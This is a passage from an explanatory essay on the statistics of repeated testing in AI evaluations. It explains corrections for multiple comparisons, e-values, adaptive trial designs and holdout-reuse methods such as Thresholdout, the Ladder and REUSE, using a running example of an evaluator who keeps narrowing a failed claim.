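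They need to know about the other four families to judge the report. The lawyer Nathan Schachtman (2014) writes in *Acknowledging Multiple Comparisons in Statistical Analysis* that even Rothman's position doesn't remove that need. Anyone who relies strictly on significance tests still has to consider how many comparisons the researcher made, including undisclosed ones.

### Plans that allow changes

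Other critics doubt that registering a plan is a sign of good inference. Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration, Severity, and Deviations*, cites Devezer and colleagues (2021) and Szollosi and Donkin (2021), who question the usual worry about using the same data twice. Szollosi and Donkin call the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research "misguided" in their subtitle. On this view, people should look harder at the theory, because a theory that could accommodate almost any result deserves little credit, whether or not somebody registered a prediction from it. The evaluator's idea that "the tool helps somewhere" could have been narrowed to any of 31 groups of families. The claim about missing code leaves much less choice, because it determines which tasks should show a gain.

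Registration might even do some harm. In his 2025 paper, Rubin suggests that researchers may become attached to a plan because they registered it, and so overlook a better test or a more informative result. Readers may also give a theory too much credit for a registered prediction that was a lucky guess. Rubin recommends that researchers say openly when a hypothesis came from the results, a practice known as "transparent HARKing". An evaluator would be doing this by publishing the whole table and presenting family A as an idea that came from it.

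Rubin also argues against registered plans that allow changes. Advocates of pre-registration often call it "a plan, not a prison", meaning that researchers may depart from the plan for good reasons. Suppose a researcher registers a standard test that assumes two groups vary by the same amount. The data violate this assumption, so the researcher switches to a test that doesn't need it. The switch is sensible, but the false-positive rate describes what would happen over many repetitions of the study. In some repetitions the researcher would keep the original test, in others they would switch, and in others a different problem would call for a different change. Nobody can list all these possibilities, so nobody can calculate the error rate for the whole procedure.

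As with other forking paths, this applies even when the researcher happens to follow the plan exactly. Changes to the plan are common. Rubin cites studies that found at least one deviation in 59% to 93% of registered psychology studies and 84% of those in neuroscience. Across five fields, the average was about three-quarters. He concludes that a registered plan that allows changes is no better than an unregistered one for working out the error rate.

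That conclusion seems too strong, because an unknown error rate may still have an upper limit. If the evaluator would only ever have chosen between two tests, each with a 2.5% error rate, the combined rate can't exceed 5%. Lakens has proposed that other researchers work out which analyses would have been defensible and check whether the result holds under them. Rubin replies that new samples could always require analyses that nobody has thought of. But he thinks a fixed plan can work where people understand the test conditions very well, as in factory quality control. Some automated AI evaluations may come close to this, since an evaluator can register the exact code that will run the model and analyse the results.

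The argument doesn't help an evaluator who improvises, because that evaluator's error rate is at least as hard to calculate. Rubin avoids this difficulty by limiting the conclusion to the test the researcher carried out, but that brings back the problem with the claim about family A.

### Evidence without stopping rules

A more radical defence relies on the likelihood principle. Under this principle, the evidence that data provide about competing hypotheses depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data, so what a researcher would have done with different data is irrelevant.

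Suppose a model succeeds on 9 of 12 tasks, and an evaluator wants to know whether its true success rate is above 50%. If the plan was to run exactly 12 tasks, a model with a 50% success rate would do at least this well 7.3% of the time. If the plan was to keep going until the third failure, such a model would do at least this well only 3.3% of the time. The same results therefore support the claim at a 5% threshold under the second plan but not the first. The likelihood ratio is the same under both plans. Nine successes and 3 failures are 4.8 times as probable if the true success rate is 75% as they are if it is 50%.

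In 1963, the psychologist Ward Edwards, with Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage, concluded that the rule for stopping an experiment is irrelevant to interpreting it, so psychologists may collect data until they have settled the question or run out of time, money or patience. On this view, the evaluator's four refusals are just calculations. They didn't change any of the 800 attempts, so they can't have weakened the evidence about family A.

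But the likelihoods only show how far to move from a starting belief, or prior. Suppose the evaluator expected before the experiment that a helpful tool would add about 5 points. The result in family A is 3.3 times as likely if the tool adds 5 points there as if it adds nothing. An evaluator who began with even odds that the tool helps in family A should now be 77% confident that it does, while one who began at 10% should be only 27% confident.

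This defence therefore depends on the evaluator using the prior they would have given the narrowed claim beforehand. Once they have seen the results, they may easily believe that family A always looked promising. A dated record of the evaluator's expectations for each family would help, so pre-registration can be useful even to someone who considers stopping rules irrelevant.

Bayesian methods, which combine a prior with the likelihoods, also don't guarantee few false positives when researchers stop when it suits them. Patra and Jha report recent work showing that the Bayes factor is unaffected by stopping rules only under certain conditions on the prior and the hypotheses. The probabilities remain consistent with the prior, but false positives may be common if the prior or the model is bad. The likelihood principle also doesn't allow a researcher to leave out data. If the five families have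 anything in common, the results from families B to E are also evidence about family A.

### Letting the families inform each other

Multilevel models use that evidence. In 2012, Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima published *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*. Gelman (2014) pointed out in a blog post, *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper*, that he now spent lots of time worrying about them, and listed the 2012 paper next to his later one on forking paths. The first commenter thought the 2012 paper's title should have mentioned its condition, which is that researchers use a multilevel model.

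Such a model treats the five families as related cases and estimates how much the tool's true effect varies between them. The observed gains have a variance of about 91 squared percentage points. Chance alone should contribute 62.5, the square of the 7.9-point standard error. That leaves about 29, or 31% of the total, for real differences between families. The model therefore keeps 31% of each family's distance from the overall average of 2 points and attributes the rest to chance, a method called partial pooling.

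| Family | Observed gain (points) | Gain after partial pooling (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17.5 | 6.9 |
| B | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| C | 0 | 1.4 |
| D | −5 | −0.2 |
| E | −6.25 | −0.6 |

The estimate for family A falls from 17.5 points to about 7, with a standard error of about 5, so it is now 1.3 standard errors above zero instead of 2.2. Under the usual normal approximation, the probability that the tool fails to help in family A rises from about 1% to 10%. The claim has lost most of its support, although nobody raised the threshold or counted the tests. The result is also the same whether the evaluator went straight to family A or got there after four refusals, because the model uses the same data either way.

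Defenders of narrowing can reasonably see partial pooling as better than a flat refusal. The evaluator learns that A is the most promising family and gets a more realistic estimate of how much the tool might help there. Partial pooling also corrects for the exaggeration that comes from choosing the family with the best result, which a stricter threshold doesn't.

However, five families are too few to show reliably how much the true effects vary. If they don't vary at all, the best estimate for every family is the overall average of 2 points. If the tool had no effect on any family, this method would estimate no variation about 59% of the time, and so give every family the overall average. Family A would get back above 1.96 standard errors if the true effects typically differed from their average by about 15 points, but that would be surprising, since the observed gains have a standard deviation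 of only 9.5, even with the effects of chance included.

The method also requires results from every family. If the evaluator reports only A and B, the last two left in the loop, their average gain is 10.6 points, so the model shrinks A's estimate towards 10.6 instead of 2. The same calculation then gives A a gain of about 13 points with a standard error of 6.5. That is 2.0 standard errors above zero, so the claim passes. An estimate from two families is very crude, but it shows that omitting the failed families can remove the method's protection.

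The evaluator might instead report all five families but argue that A is a special case and shouldn't be pooled with the others. That could be right if, for example, A is the only family with large code bases and the evaluator wrote down before the experiment that the tool would matter most there. The argument is much weaker if the evaluator thought of it only after A came first, because they could probably have found something special about whichever family came first.

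## The case that retries are acceptable when they are paid for

Partial pooling replaces the pass mark with a better estimate. Other methods keep the pass mark and allow several tries while holding the familywise error rate at 2.5%. These methods require a stricter standard of proof, and the evaluator usually has to set the rules before seeing any results. How much stricter the standard must be depends heavily on whether the evaluator wants to continue testing after a success or after a failure.

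### Going on after a success and after a failure

In a fixed-sequence test, a researcher orders the claims beforehand and tests each one at the full significance level until one fails. *Detailed statistical analysis plan for the target temperature management*, written for a trial of cardiac arrest survivors, describes a version with survival first, then five other outcomes, each tested at 5%. After the first non-significant result, the researchers would treat the remaining outcomes as unproven without testing them.

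The researcher doesn't have to divide the error allowance among the claims, however long the list is. Testing stops at the first claim that fails, so a false claim can pass only if the first false claim on the list does. At the evaluator's threshold, that first false claim has a 2.5% chance of passing.

The narrowing loop instead continues after each failure and stops at the first success. A fixed-sequence test that began with all five families would have stopped at the first line of the evaluator's table, where p = 0.29.

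But suppose the evaluator had registered the same five claims in reverse, starting with family A and then adding B, C, D and E. Family A passes at p = 0.013. The claim about A and B fails at 0.029, just above the 0.025 threshold, and testing stops. The evaluator ends up with the same claim the loop produced, but this time the error rate really is 2.5%, because widening a claim after a success doesn't raise the error rate the way narrowing it after a failure does.

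However, the evaluator has to put A first before seeing the results. Starting with B would have ended the test immediately, at p = 0.32. The order may come from expert knowledge or separate data, but not from the data used in the tests, as Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) stress in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, a guide to choosing the settings of AI models.

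A researcher who wants to continue testing after a failure has to divide the allowance in advance. Wiens proposed the fallback procedure for this in 2003. *Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses* (2017) gives a version with two claims, each assigned half the allowance. If the first claim passes, its half carries over and the second is tested with the full allowance. If the first fails, the second still has its own half. According to *The Fallback Procedure for Evaluating a Single Family of Hypotheses*, the procedure is a good alternative to the fixed sequence when researchers doubt that their first test has enough power.

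*Familywise Error Rate Control by Interactive Unmasking* (2020) describes the procedure as similar to a budget for failures. A researcher who wants to allow five failures tests each claim at 0.5%, a fifth of the total allowed error rate, and stops after the fifth failure. Successes don't count toward the limit. Until a false claim passes, every false claim tested has counted as a failure, so at most five false claims get a chance to be the first to pass, each with a probability of 0.5%.

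Medical researchers use the same idea to move from all patients to a subgroup. *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III* describes trials that test a drug on everyone at a reduced significance level and, if that fails, use the remaining significance level to test it in patients with a particular biological marker. An evaluator could have registered a threshold of 0.01 for the claim about all five families and 0.015 for the claim about family A. The broad claim would have failed, but family A would have passed with its p-value of 0.013.

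Here a narrowed claim passes after a refusal without raising the error rate. The evaluator could even relax the thresholds slightly, because the two tests have a correlation of 0.45 and so tend to be wrong together. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* notes that allowing for this correlation improves the design. But the retry only works if the evaluator named A beforehand and reserved more than half the allowance for it.

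Draft guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, discusses a trial in which a drug fails on the main outcome but seems to reduce deaths. Researchers can't formally test the effect on deaths after the main test has failed, though it "may be difficult to ignore". The FDA suggests making deaths a second main outcome from the start, with its own share of the allowance for false positives.

### Equal shares

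The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate of 0.025 equally among the claims. With five claims, each gets a threshold of 0.005, so family A's p-value of 0.0134 fails. It would have failed even with two claims, which would set the threshold at 0.0125. The correction works however the tests are related, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the chances of each error.

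Dividing the 2.5% threshold by five is correct if the evaluator listed five claims beforehand. An evaluator who drops the worst family each time has to correct for all 31 combinations of families that could have been tested. If the tool is useless and each test uses a 0.5% threshold, this evaluator's chance of a false pass is still above 2.5% and could be as high as 7.2%, by the same kind of calculation that gave 22.6% for the unadjusted loop. Dividing by 31 solves this, but each test then needs a p-value of 0.0008 or lower, which means a z of at least 3.15.

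### Testing every group

Closed testing does not divide the allowance among the tests. For each of the 31 groups of families, the evaluator tests the null hypothesis that the tool helps in none of the group's families, using the full 2.5% level each time. They may claim that the tool helps in family A only if they reject this null for all 16 groups that include A.

Suppose the tool is useless in B, C and D but helps in A and E. A false claim about B, C or D can pass only if the test of B, C and D as a group wrongly rejects its null, which happens with probability 2.5%. The chance of making any false claim about a family is therefore at most 2.5%.

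In the example, the evaluator can test each group by its average gain. The z is 2.21 for family A alone, 1.90 for A and B together, and 0.57 for all five families. Of the 16 groups that include A, only A alone exceeds 1.96, so the claim about A fails. The evaluator might prefer a test that is more sensitive to a large gain in one family, such as a Bonferroni correction within each group, but for the group of all five that would again mean comparing A's p-value of 0.013 with a threshold of 0.005.

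Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, used the parts of closed testing that researchers normally throw away. Usually the researcher chooses an error rate and the procedure returns a list of findings. They reversed this, so the researcher picks any set of findings after seeing the data, and the procedure returns a bound on how many of them are true.

In one worked example, closed testing rejects the first of three null hypotheses. It doesn't reject the second or third individually, but it does reject the hypothesis that both are true. A researcher who ignores the first finding and picks the other two can therefore be confident that at least one of those two nulls is false, without knowing which. The bounds for all possible sets share a single 2.5% risk of error (or whatever level the researcher chose), so the researcher can compare every set and choose the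 most appealing. *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) points out that they can also revise this choice as often as they like.

In a sense, this permits the narrowing loop. The evaluator may drop E, then D, then C, and report whatever group remains. But because the test of all five families failed, closed testing rejects nothing. The bound for every one of the 31 groups is "at least zero true findings", so no group the evaluator chooses supports a claim.

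### Spending an allowance and earning it back

An evaluator who doesn't know how many claims they'll want to test can use alpha spending, where alpha is the error allowance. They start with a total allowance of 2.5%, decide how much of it to use on each test before running that test, and never use more than remains. If they use half of what is left each time, there is always some left for another test.

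| Families in the claim | One-sided p | Level with equal shares | Level when spending half of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.0125 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.0063 |
| A, B, C | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.0031 |
| A, B | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.0016 |
| A | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.0008 |

The threshold for the fifth test is 1/32 of the allowance, or about 0.0008, and family A's p-value is 17 times that. The same amount remains after five failures. Even this calculation assumes that the evaluator fixed the order of dropping families beforehand.

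*Alpha-Investing* (Foster and Stine, 2008) added a reward for success. A failed claim reduces the account and a successful one adds to it, so a researcher with many true claims can keep testing indefinitely. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) attributes the method's extra power to these additions. In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. It limits the expected number of false passes relative to the expected number of passes, but not the chance of at least one false pass when some of the claims are true.

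The narrowing loop stops at its first success, so it can't benefit from the error budget that a success adds. Until then, each failed test only reduces the budget, as in alpha spending.

*Tacet* (Abuah, 2026) builds these accounts into a programming language that deducts from a researcher's balance for each statistical claim. By default, the account opens at 0.025, each claim uses up half the balance, and each success adds 0.025. In Abuah's example, two claims have p-values of 0.002 and 0.014. If the researcher tests the stronger claim first, it passes at a level of 0.0125, the success raises the next level to 0.019, and the weaker claim passes too. If the researcher tests the weaker claim first on the same data, it fails at 0.0125 and only the stronger one passes.

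Abuah also applied the method to the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, which ranks AI systems by how many real software problems they fix. The ranking of 134 submissions implies 8,911 claims that one system beats another. None passed when tested in the order a reader meets them. The problems come from only 12 software projects, and Abuah's test treats each project as one unit, so the smallest p-value it can produce is about 0.0005. After five failures, the significance level for the next claim is 0.0004, which is below that minimum, so no later claim could pass.

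Most findings can survive the accounting for repeated tests. When Abuah tested whether step-by-step reasoning changed a model's score on 26 tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, 21 claims passed an ordinary 5% test and 19 survived the accounting. A researcher with many strong effects loses few claims this way. But a run of early failures leaves later claims little chance of passing, and anyone who keeps narrowing a failed hypothesis and retesting it starts with such a run.

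### Betting against a claim

E-values let an evaluator keep collecting data and retesting the same claim without deciding in advance how many times to test it. An e-value measures evidence against the null hypothesis. It is never negative, and it averages at most 1 if the null is true. It can be understood as the money an evaluator would have after starting with $1 and betting against the null at odds that would be fair if the null were true.

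For example, the evaluator could bet $1 that the tool adds 10 points in family A. The bet returns the $1 multiplied by how many times as likely the observed gain is if the tool adds 10 points as if it adds nothing. For the observed gain of 17.5 points, that ratio is 7.4, so the $1 becomes $7.40. If the observed gain had been zero, the evaluator would have had 45 cents left.

Ville's inequality limits how often someone can get rich in a fair game. If the null is true and the evaluator starts with $1, the chance that the money *ever* reaches $40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%, no matter how many bets the evaluator makes. Otherwise the evaluator could stop at $40 and leave with more than $1 on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. An evaluator who wants a 2.5% error rate can therefore accept a claim as soon as the money reaches $40.

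Family A's $7.40 is far short of $40, although the same data passed an ordinary test. Even a bet on exactly 17.5 points would have returned only $11.60. Bets of this type need a z of at least 2.72 to reach $40 in one round, compared with 1.96 to pass the ordinary test.

In return, the evaluator can look at the result, decide to continue, and multiply what they already have by the next e-value. This is called optional continuation, and it doesn't require planning the number of rounds in advance. Suppose family A was the registered claim from the start. The evaluator runs another 160 attempts and sees a gain of 12.5 points, which multiplies the money by 3.3, to about $24.50. A third round with a gain of 10 points multiplies it by 2.2, to about $54.60, and the claim passes.

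Patra and Jha also tried an e-value procedure with a 5% limit in their simulation of 100 looks, and it gave false positives only 2.2% of the time. The evaluator's running total is a simple e-process, a sequence that remains a valid e-value whenever the evaluator stops. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to monitor AI agents while they work.

E-values let an evaluator stop or continue testing at will, but they don't make the narrowing loop safe, because Ville's inequality applies to a series of bets against one null hypothesis. An evaluator who collects more data on family A is still betting against "the tool does nothing in A", but switching to family B starts a bet against a different null, and the winnings from A aren't evidence about B.

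If the evaluator bets a new $1 on each of five claims, each dollar has a 2.5% chance of reaching $40 when the tool is useless, and the chance that at least one does can be as high as 12.5%. To keep the total at 2.5%, the evaluator can split the original dollar into five shares of 20 cents. A share has to grow 200-fold to reach $40, so each claim needs an e-value of 200. After the three rounds above, family A's share would be worth about $10.90 instead of $54.60, and the evaluator would have to keep testing to reach $40.

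The evaluator can move money between families by betting against the single null hypothesis that the tool helps in none of the five, with the dollar split equally among them in the first round. The five e-values in the example average 1.8, so the evaluator then has $1.80 and can bet all of it on new attempts in family A. Reaching $40 would show only that the tool helps in at least one family. A claim about A in particular must also pass closed testing.

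### Narrowing in the middle of a trial

Medical researchers have combined these ideas for decades in adaptive enrichment trials. Such a trial begins with a broad group of patients. After an interim analysis, researchers may continue with only the subgroup that seems to benefit, and the final test uses data from both stages.

With a combination test, researchers can choose a trial's second-stage subgroup or sample size after seeing the first-stage results. The first-stage patients give one p-value, and the second-stage patients, who are all new, give another. In a version based on Fisher's product test, the trial succeeds if the two p-values multiplied together are no more than 0.0038, which happens 2.5% of the time if the drug does nothing. The choice doesn't raise this rate, because the second p-value comes from fresh data.

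Suppose the evaluator had registered this test, together with closed testing and a Bonferroni correction for the first stage, and then chose family A after the original 800 attempts and ran 160 new attempts there. The hardest of the 16 nulls to reject is the one covering all five families. Its first-stage p-value is five times 0.0134, or 0.067. The second-stage p-value must then be at most 0.0038/0.067, or about 0.057, which requires a gain of about 12.5 points. An evaluator who discarded the first 800 attempts and ran an ordinary test on the new ones would need a gain of 15.5 points.

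The promising first round therefore deserves some weight, though much less than the loop would give it. It could also have counted against the claim. If the evaluator had registered the average gain as the first-stage test, the new attempts would have needed a gain of about 18 points, because the average includes the poor results in the other families. The evaluator has to choose both the first-stage test and the rule for combining the stages before seeing the results.

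Evaluators do not have to fix the choice of subgroup in advance. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, emphasise that researchers can make changes after the first stage that they had not planned for. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can calculate the error rate of an evaluator who improvises. Nobody has to know what the evaluator would have done with different results, as long as the first-stage test and the combining rule were fixed in advance and the second stage uses new data. An evaluator can still register a rule for choosing the subgroup, such as "continue with the best family", so that others can check that they followed it.

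Brannath and Fischer also proved that adaptive designs and sequential e-values are mathematically equivalent. The link is the conditional error, the chance of a false positive that the researchers may still take in the second stage. In the example it is 5.7%, up from the original 2.5%. Dividing the conditional error by the original 2.5% gives the first e-value, about 2.27, so the evaluator's dollar has grown to $2.27. In the second stage, the evaluator stakes all of it on a bet that pays about 17.6 times the stake if the test passes and nothing if it fails. A pass brings the money to the $40 needed.

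The ordinary test of a single claim is also an all-or-nothing bet. It turns $1 into $40 if z exceeds 1.96 and into nothing otherwise. This uses the whole error allowance, so it can pass family A at a z of 2.21 when the more cautious bet on 10 points can't. But an evaluator who loses has nothing left to bet with. Brannath and Fischer point out that no method offers both advantages in full. They note that the tests used in clinical trials are generally designed to use up the allowance, while e-values usually leave some unused so that researchers can continue later or choose a different error rate.

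### What the evaluator pays

The most obvious drawback of correcting for multiple tests is lower statistical power. Correcting for five claims cuts the chance of detecting a true 17.5-point gain in family A from 60% to 36%, and correcting for all 31 groups cuts it to 17%.

The evaluator can make up for this with more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, they need about 130 attempts with the tool and 130 without for a single claim, 190 of each for five claims, and 260 of each for all 31. Doubling the number of patients in a clinical trial can be prohibitively expensive, but many AI evaluators can double their attempts overnight. They can often afford the extra attempts, so they have little excuse for retrying without correcting for the number of claims tested.

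Listing the claims may be harder. Closed testing and the method of Goeman and Solari both require a finite list of hypotheses written beforehand. The 31 groups of families are easy to list, but an idea that comes from reading the logs, such as "the tool helps when the prompt lacks relevant code", wouldn't be on it. One could write a long list to cover every possibility, but *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) warns that the method loses power quickly when there are hundreds of hypotheses, because the bounds have to hold for so many sets at once.

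Alpha spending and alpha-investing work without a list, provided the researcher counts every test honestly. Abuah's guarantee depends on the account including every claim the researcher tested. If someone tests a claim, dislikes the result and deletes it before logging it, that test uses none of the error budget, and the software can't detect the omission. Abuah concludes that only an outside record with a timestamp can solve this problem.

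Whether an evaluator can reuse data depends on when they chose the claims. If they fixed the claims and their order beforehand, Bonferroni, fallback and closed testing all remain valid when every test uses the same 800 attempts. If they choose each claim along the way, its p-value has to be valid given everything they knew when they chose it. This generally requires either new attempts or a correction designed for reused test data.

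Ignoring the condition can make the accounting meaningless. Abuah re-ran the SWE-bench claims from smallest p-value to largest, which the guarantee forbids, and the account supported 6,545 of the 8,911 claims. It supported none in the order a reader meets them, and a median of 28 over 500 random orders. Tacet blocks some kinds of selection, for instance by recording when a program chose its sample by looking at outcomes, but it doesn't check how the researcher chose the order of the claims. Even the permitted orders lacked a full guarantee, because all the comparisons use the same pool of problems and Abuah didn't verify that each p-value was valid given the earlier ones.

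## How much a reused test set gives away

Most of these accounting methods don't cover adaptive analysis, in which an evaluator chooses each new claim after seeing earlier results on the same data. Adaptive data analysis, a field of theoretical computer science that took shape around 2014, studies which results such an evaluator can still trust. In the worst case, adaptive reuse quickly makes a test set unreliable, but researchers disagree about how close ordinary evaluators come to it.

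### Finding a pattern in noise

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst working on data with no real pattern to find. The data has 20,000 items, each with 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a random label of +1 or −1. Half the items form the training set and the other half the holdout. The analyst keeps an attribute only if its correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and is at least one standard error in size in each. About 500 attributes pass by luck. To predict the label, the analyst adds up these attributes, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation.

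This method scored over 63% on the holdout, where the standard error is only half a point, even though no method can predict random labels more than 50% of the time on new items. Each surviving attribute alone would predict the label correctly about 50.6% of the time on the holdout, and combining 500 of them is enough to reach 63%. The analyst used the holdout only for a quick check on each attribute, but 10,000 checks revealed enough about its labels to invalidate the final test.

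Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst can study the training set freely and submits each figure they want to check, such as a classifier's accuracy. The program then follows these steps:

1. It calculates the figure on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points plus a little random noise, it returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
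3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with noise added and deducts one from a budget for such corrections.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing whether any one person belongs to it. If no single item noticeably affects the answers, the analyst can't tailor a claim to the particular items in the holdout. Thresholdout prevented the false 63% in the demonstration, and the analyst still found a good classifier when Dwork and colleagues gave 20 attributes a real connection to the label. Only overfitted claims use up the budget, so the number of accurate claims an analyst can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout.

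The formal guarantee, though, requires a holdout of about a million items to keep five claims accurate to within 10 percentage points, with a 2.5% risk of error and a budget of one correction. An evaluator with 800 attempts would get no guarantee. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof aren't meant for direct use, and they used less demanding ones in the experiment.

An analyst who fixes all the questions beforehand can use a sample of n items to accurately answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n. The limit is much lower when the analyst chooses each question after seeing earlier answers. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) showed that, in the worst case, no computationally efficient method can then keep the answers accurate beyond roughly n³ questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness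 of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered that limit to on the order of n², which existing methods already roughly achieve.

Hardt and Ullman's proof describes an analyst who reconstructs the hidden sample one item at a time. The proof uses fingerprinting codes, which computer scientists invented to trace pirated films and software back to the buyers. The analyst asks roughly n² specially designed questions, and accurate answers reveal one item in the sample. The analyst then excludes that item and starts again. After recovering nearly all the items, the analyst can easily write a question for which the sample gives a badly wrong answer.

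This attack needs unusual conditions. Each item must have many attributes relative to the sample size, and the analyst must know the data's true distribution in advance. An evaluator who already knew the tool's true effect in every family would have no reason to test it. The evaluator also asked only five questions, whereas n² is 640,000 for 800 attempts. The lower bounds rule out a computationally efficient method that protects against every possible analyst, but they don't show that five retries are dangerous.

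### The Ladder

Machine learning competitions are closer to the evaluator's situation. The company Kaggle hosts contests in which teams predict hidden labels and see their scores on a public leaderboard, which uses only some of those labels. Teams can keep resubmitting and learn from each score.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe how to cheat a leaderboard that reuses its test set, without building a model. A participant submits sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 yes-or-no labels, 400 random submissions should raise the leaderboard score to about 57%, while the true accuracy stays at 50%.

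The Ladder limits what the leaderboard reveals. It stores each participant's best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded. Otherwise it shows the old best score again, so the participant can't tell whether the submission was slightly better, slightly worse or much worse.

The proof works by counting the possible submissions. Each answer from the leaderboard could lead a participant to make a different next submission, so the possible submissions form a branching tree. With exact scores, the tree branches widely at every step. With the Ladder, most answers repeat the previous one, and a score between 0 and 1 can improve by a margin of 0.01 at most 100 times. A list of when the improvements happened and what the new scores were is enough to identify any point on the tree. This keeps the number of possible submissions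 small enough to correct for all of them at once.

Under the random-guess attack, the error with exact scores grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 to 10,000 submissions makes it ten times larger. The Ladder's guaranteed limit on the error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of that number, so it rises by only about a quarter over the same range. Blum and Hardt re-ran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid submissions using the Ladder and got almost the same rankings as Kaggle, but little overfitting had occurred in that contest.

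They suggest that this may be why reused test sets often cause little trouble. Researchers who only care whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect using the Ladder. The protection weakens if one participant can get feedback through several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

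### Counting the claims within reach

The same kind of counting shows how much the narrowing loop should reveal about the test set. Suppose a colleague keeps the 800 attempts and tells the evaluator only "passed" or "refused" after each test. The evaluator stops at the first pass or after five tries.

The evaluator chooses the first claim before learning anything. Any second claim follows one refusal, and any third follows two, so only one history can precede each test. The 800 attempts can't influence which claim the evaluator chooses, even if the evaluator is improvising, because every set of attempts that leads to a second test produces the same message. The evaluator could therefore test only five claims, just as if they had written them all down beforehand. Dividing the 2.5% allowance by five, as in the Bonferroni correction, keeps the familywise error rate at or below 2.5%.

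The evaluator can improvise, as in an adaptive enrichment trial, as long as they learn nothing else from the 800 attempts. They can still read papers or run a separate pilot between tests.

Dwork and colleagues proved more generally that a test's error rate is at most its ordinary rate multiplied by the number of possible histories before it. If the evaluator kept testing after a pass, there would be 16 possible histories before the fifth test and 31 possible claims over all five tests. If each refusal came with a score rounded to one of ten values, those counts would be 10,000 and 11,111.

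In the running example, the evaluator sees the exact gain in every family, so the number of possible histories is vast. But if every claim has the form "the tool helps in this group of families", only 31 claims are possible. The evaluator can correct for the smaller of the two numbers.

| What the evaluator learns | Claims within reach | Threshold for p | Gain needed in family A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
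| Nothing, because there is only one registered test | 1 | 0.025 | 15.5 |
| Only "refused", over at most five tests | 5 | 0.005 | 20.4 |
| The gain in every family | 31 | 0.0008 | 24.9 |
| "Refused" and one of ten rounded scores, with no limit on the kind of claim | 11,111 | 0.000002 | 36 |

The observed gain of 17.5 points is enough only for the first row. The third row is slightly stricter than necessary, because the 31 groups overlap and their results are positively correlated. The calculation that put the loop's error rate at no more than 22.6% also shows that a z of 3.02 would be enough, instead of the table's 3.15. That would lower the gain needed in family A to about 24 points.

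The correction therefore depends on how many claims a researcher could have ended up testing, not on how many tests they ran. A researcher who looks at all five families and then runs a single test on A needs a stricter threshold than one who is told "refused" four times and nothing else.

Even a small detail, such as the average gain, can reveal the result for a single family. Suppose the colleague reports it with each refusal, and it is 2 points over all five families and 4.0625 over the first four. The five gains then add up to 10 points and the first four to 16.25, so the tool must have lowered success in family E by 6.25 points.

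An evaluator who reads the logs learns so much that counting gives no useful threshold. The evaluator needs new attempts to test any idea that comes from the logs.

### Two hundred rounds on one test set

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this counting argument to AI systems that improve themselves. In each round, an AI agent proposes several changes to a system, and a fixed test set determines whether any of them replaces the current version. Under the paper's method, REUSE, the agent learns only which change won, if any, and doesn't see scores or results on individual items.

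A history then consists of the rounds in which a candidate won and which candidate it was. Suppose there are K candidates per round, and p of them have won promotion in the t − 1 rounds before round t. There are C(t − 1, p) ways to choose the rounds with promotions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are Kᵖ ways to choose the winners. REUSE gives each comparison in round t an error allowance of

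δ = α × w × v / (C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹)

Here α is the allowance for the whole run. The weight w = 1/(t(t + 1)) divides it among the rounds, and v = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) divides it among the possible numbers of earlier promotions. The extra K covers the candidates in the current round. The allowances for all possible histories add up to at most α.

The narrowing loop is a simple case of this. It has one candidate per round and no earlier promotions, because it stops at the first pass, so the denominator is 1. An evaluator who plans at most five tests and weights them equally gets 0.025/5, or 0.005, for each, as before.

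With eight candidates per round and five earlier promotions, there are about 81 trillion possible histories before round 200. But the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect grows much more slowly than the number of histories, because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of 1/δ. With an overall allowance of 5%, it is only about 2.7 times as large in round 200 as in round 1.

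Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a forest dataset. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that predicts the type of tree cover. They repeated this 30 times with each promotion rule and measured the true effect of every promotion on 50,000 separate examples. They called a promotion false if it brought no improvement on those examples. The table shows the results with 2,000 test items.

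| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final true gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins (best-of-K) | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Ordinary test at 5% for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Equal shares of 5% over all 1,600 possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
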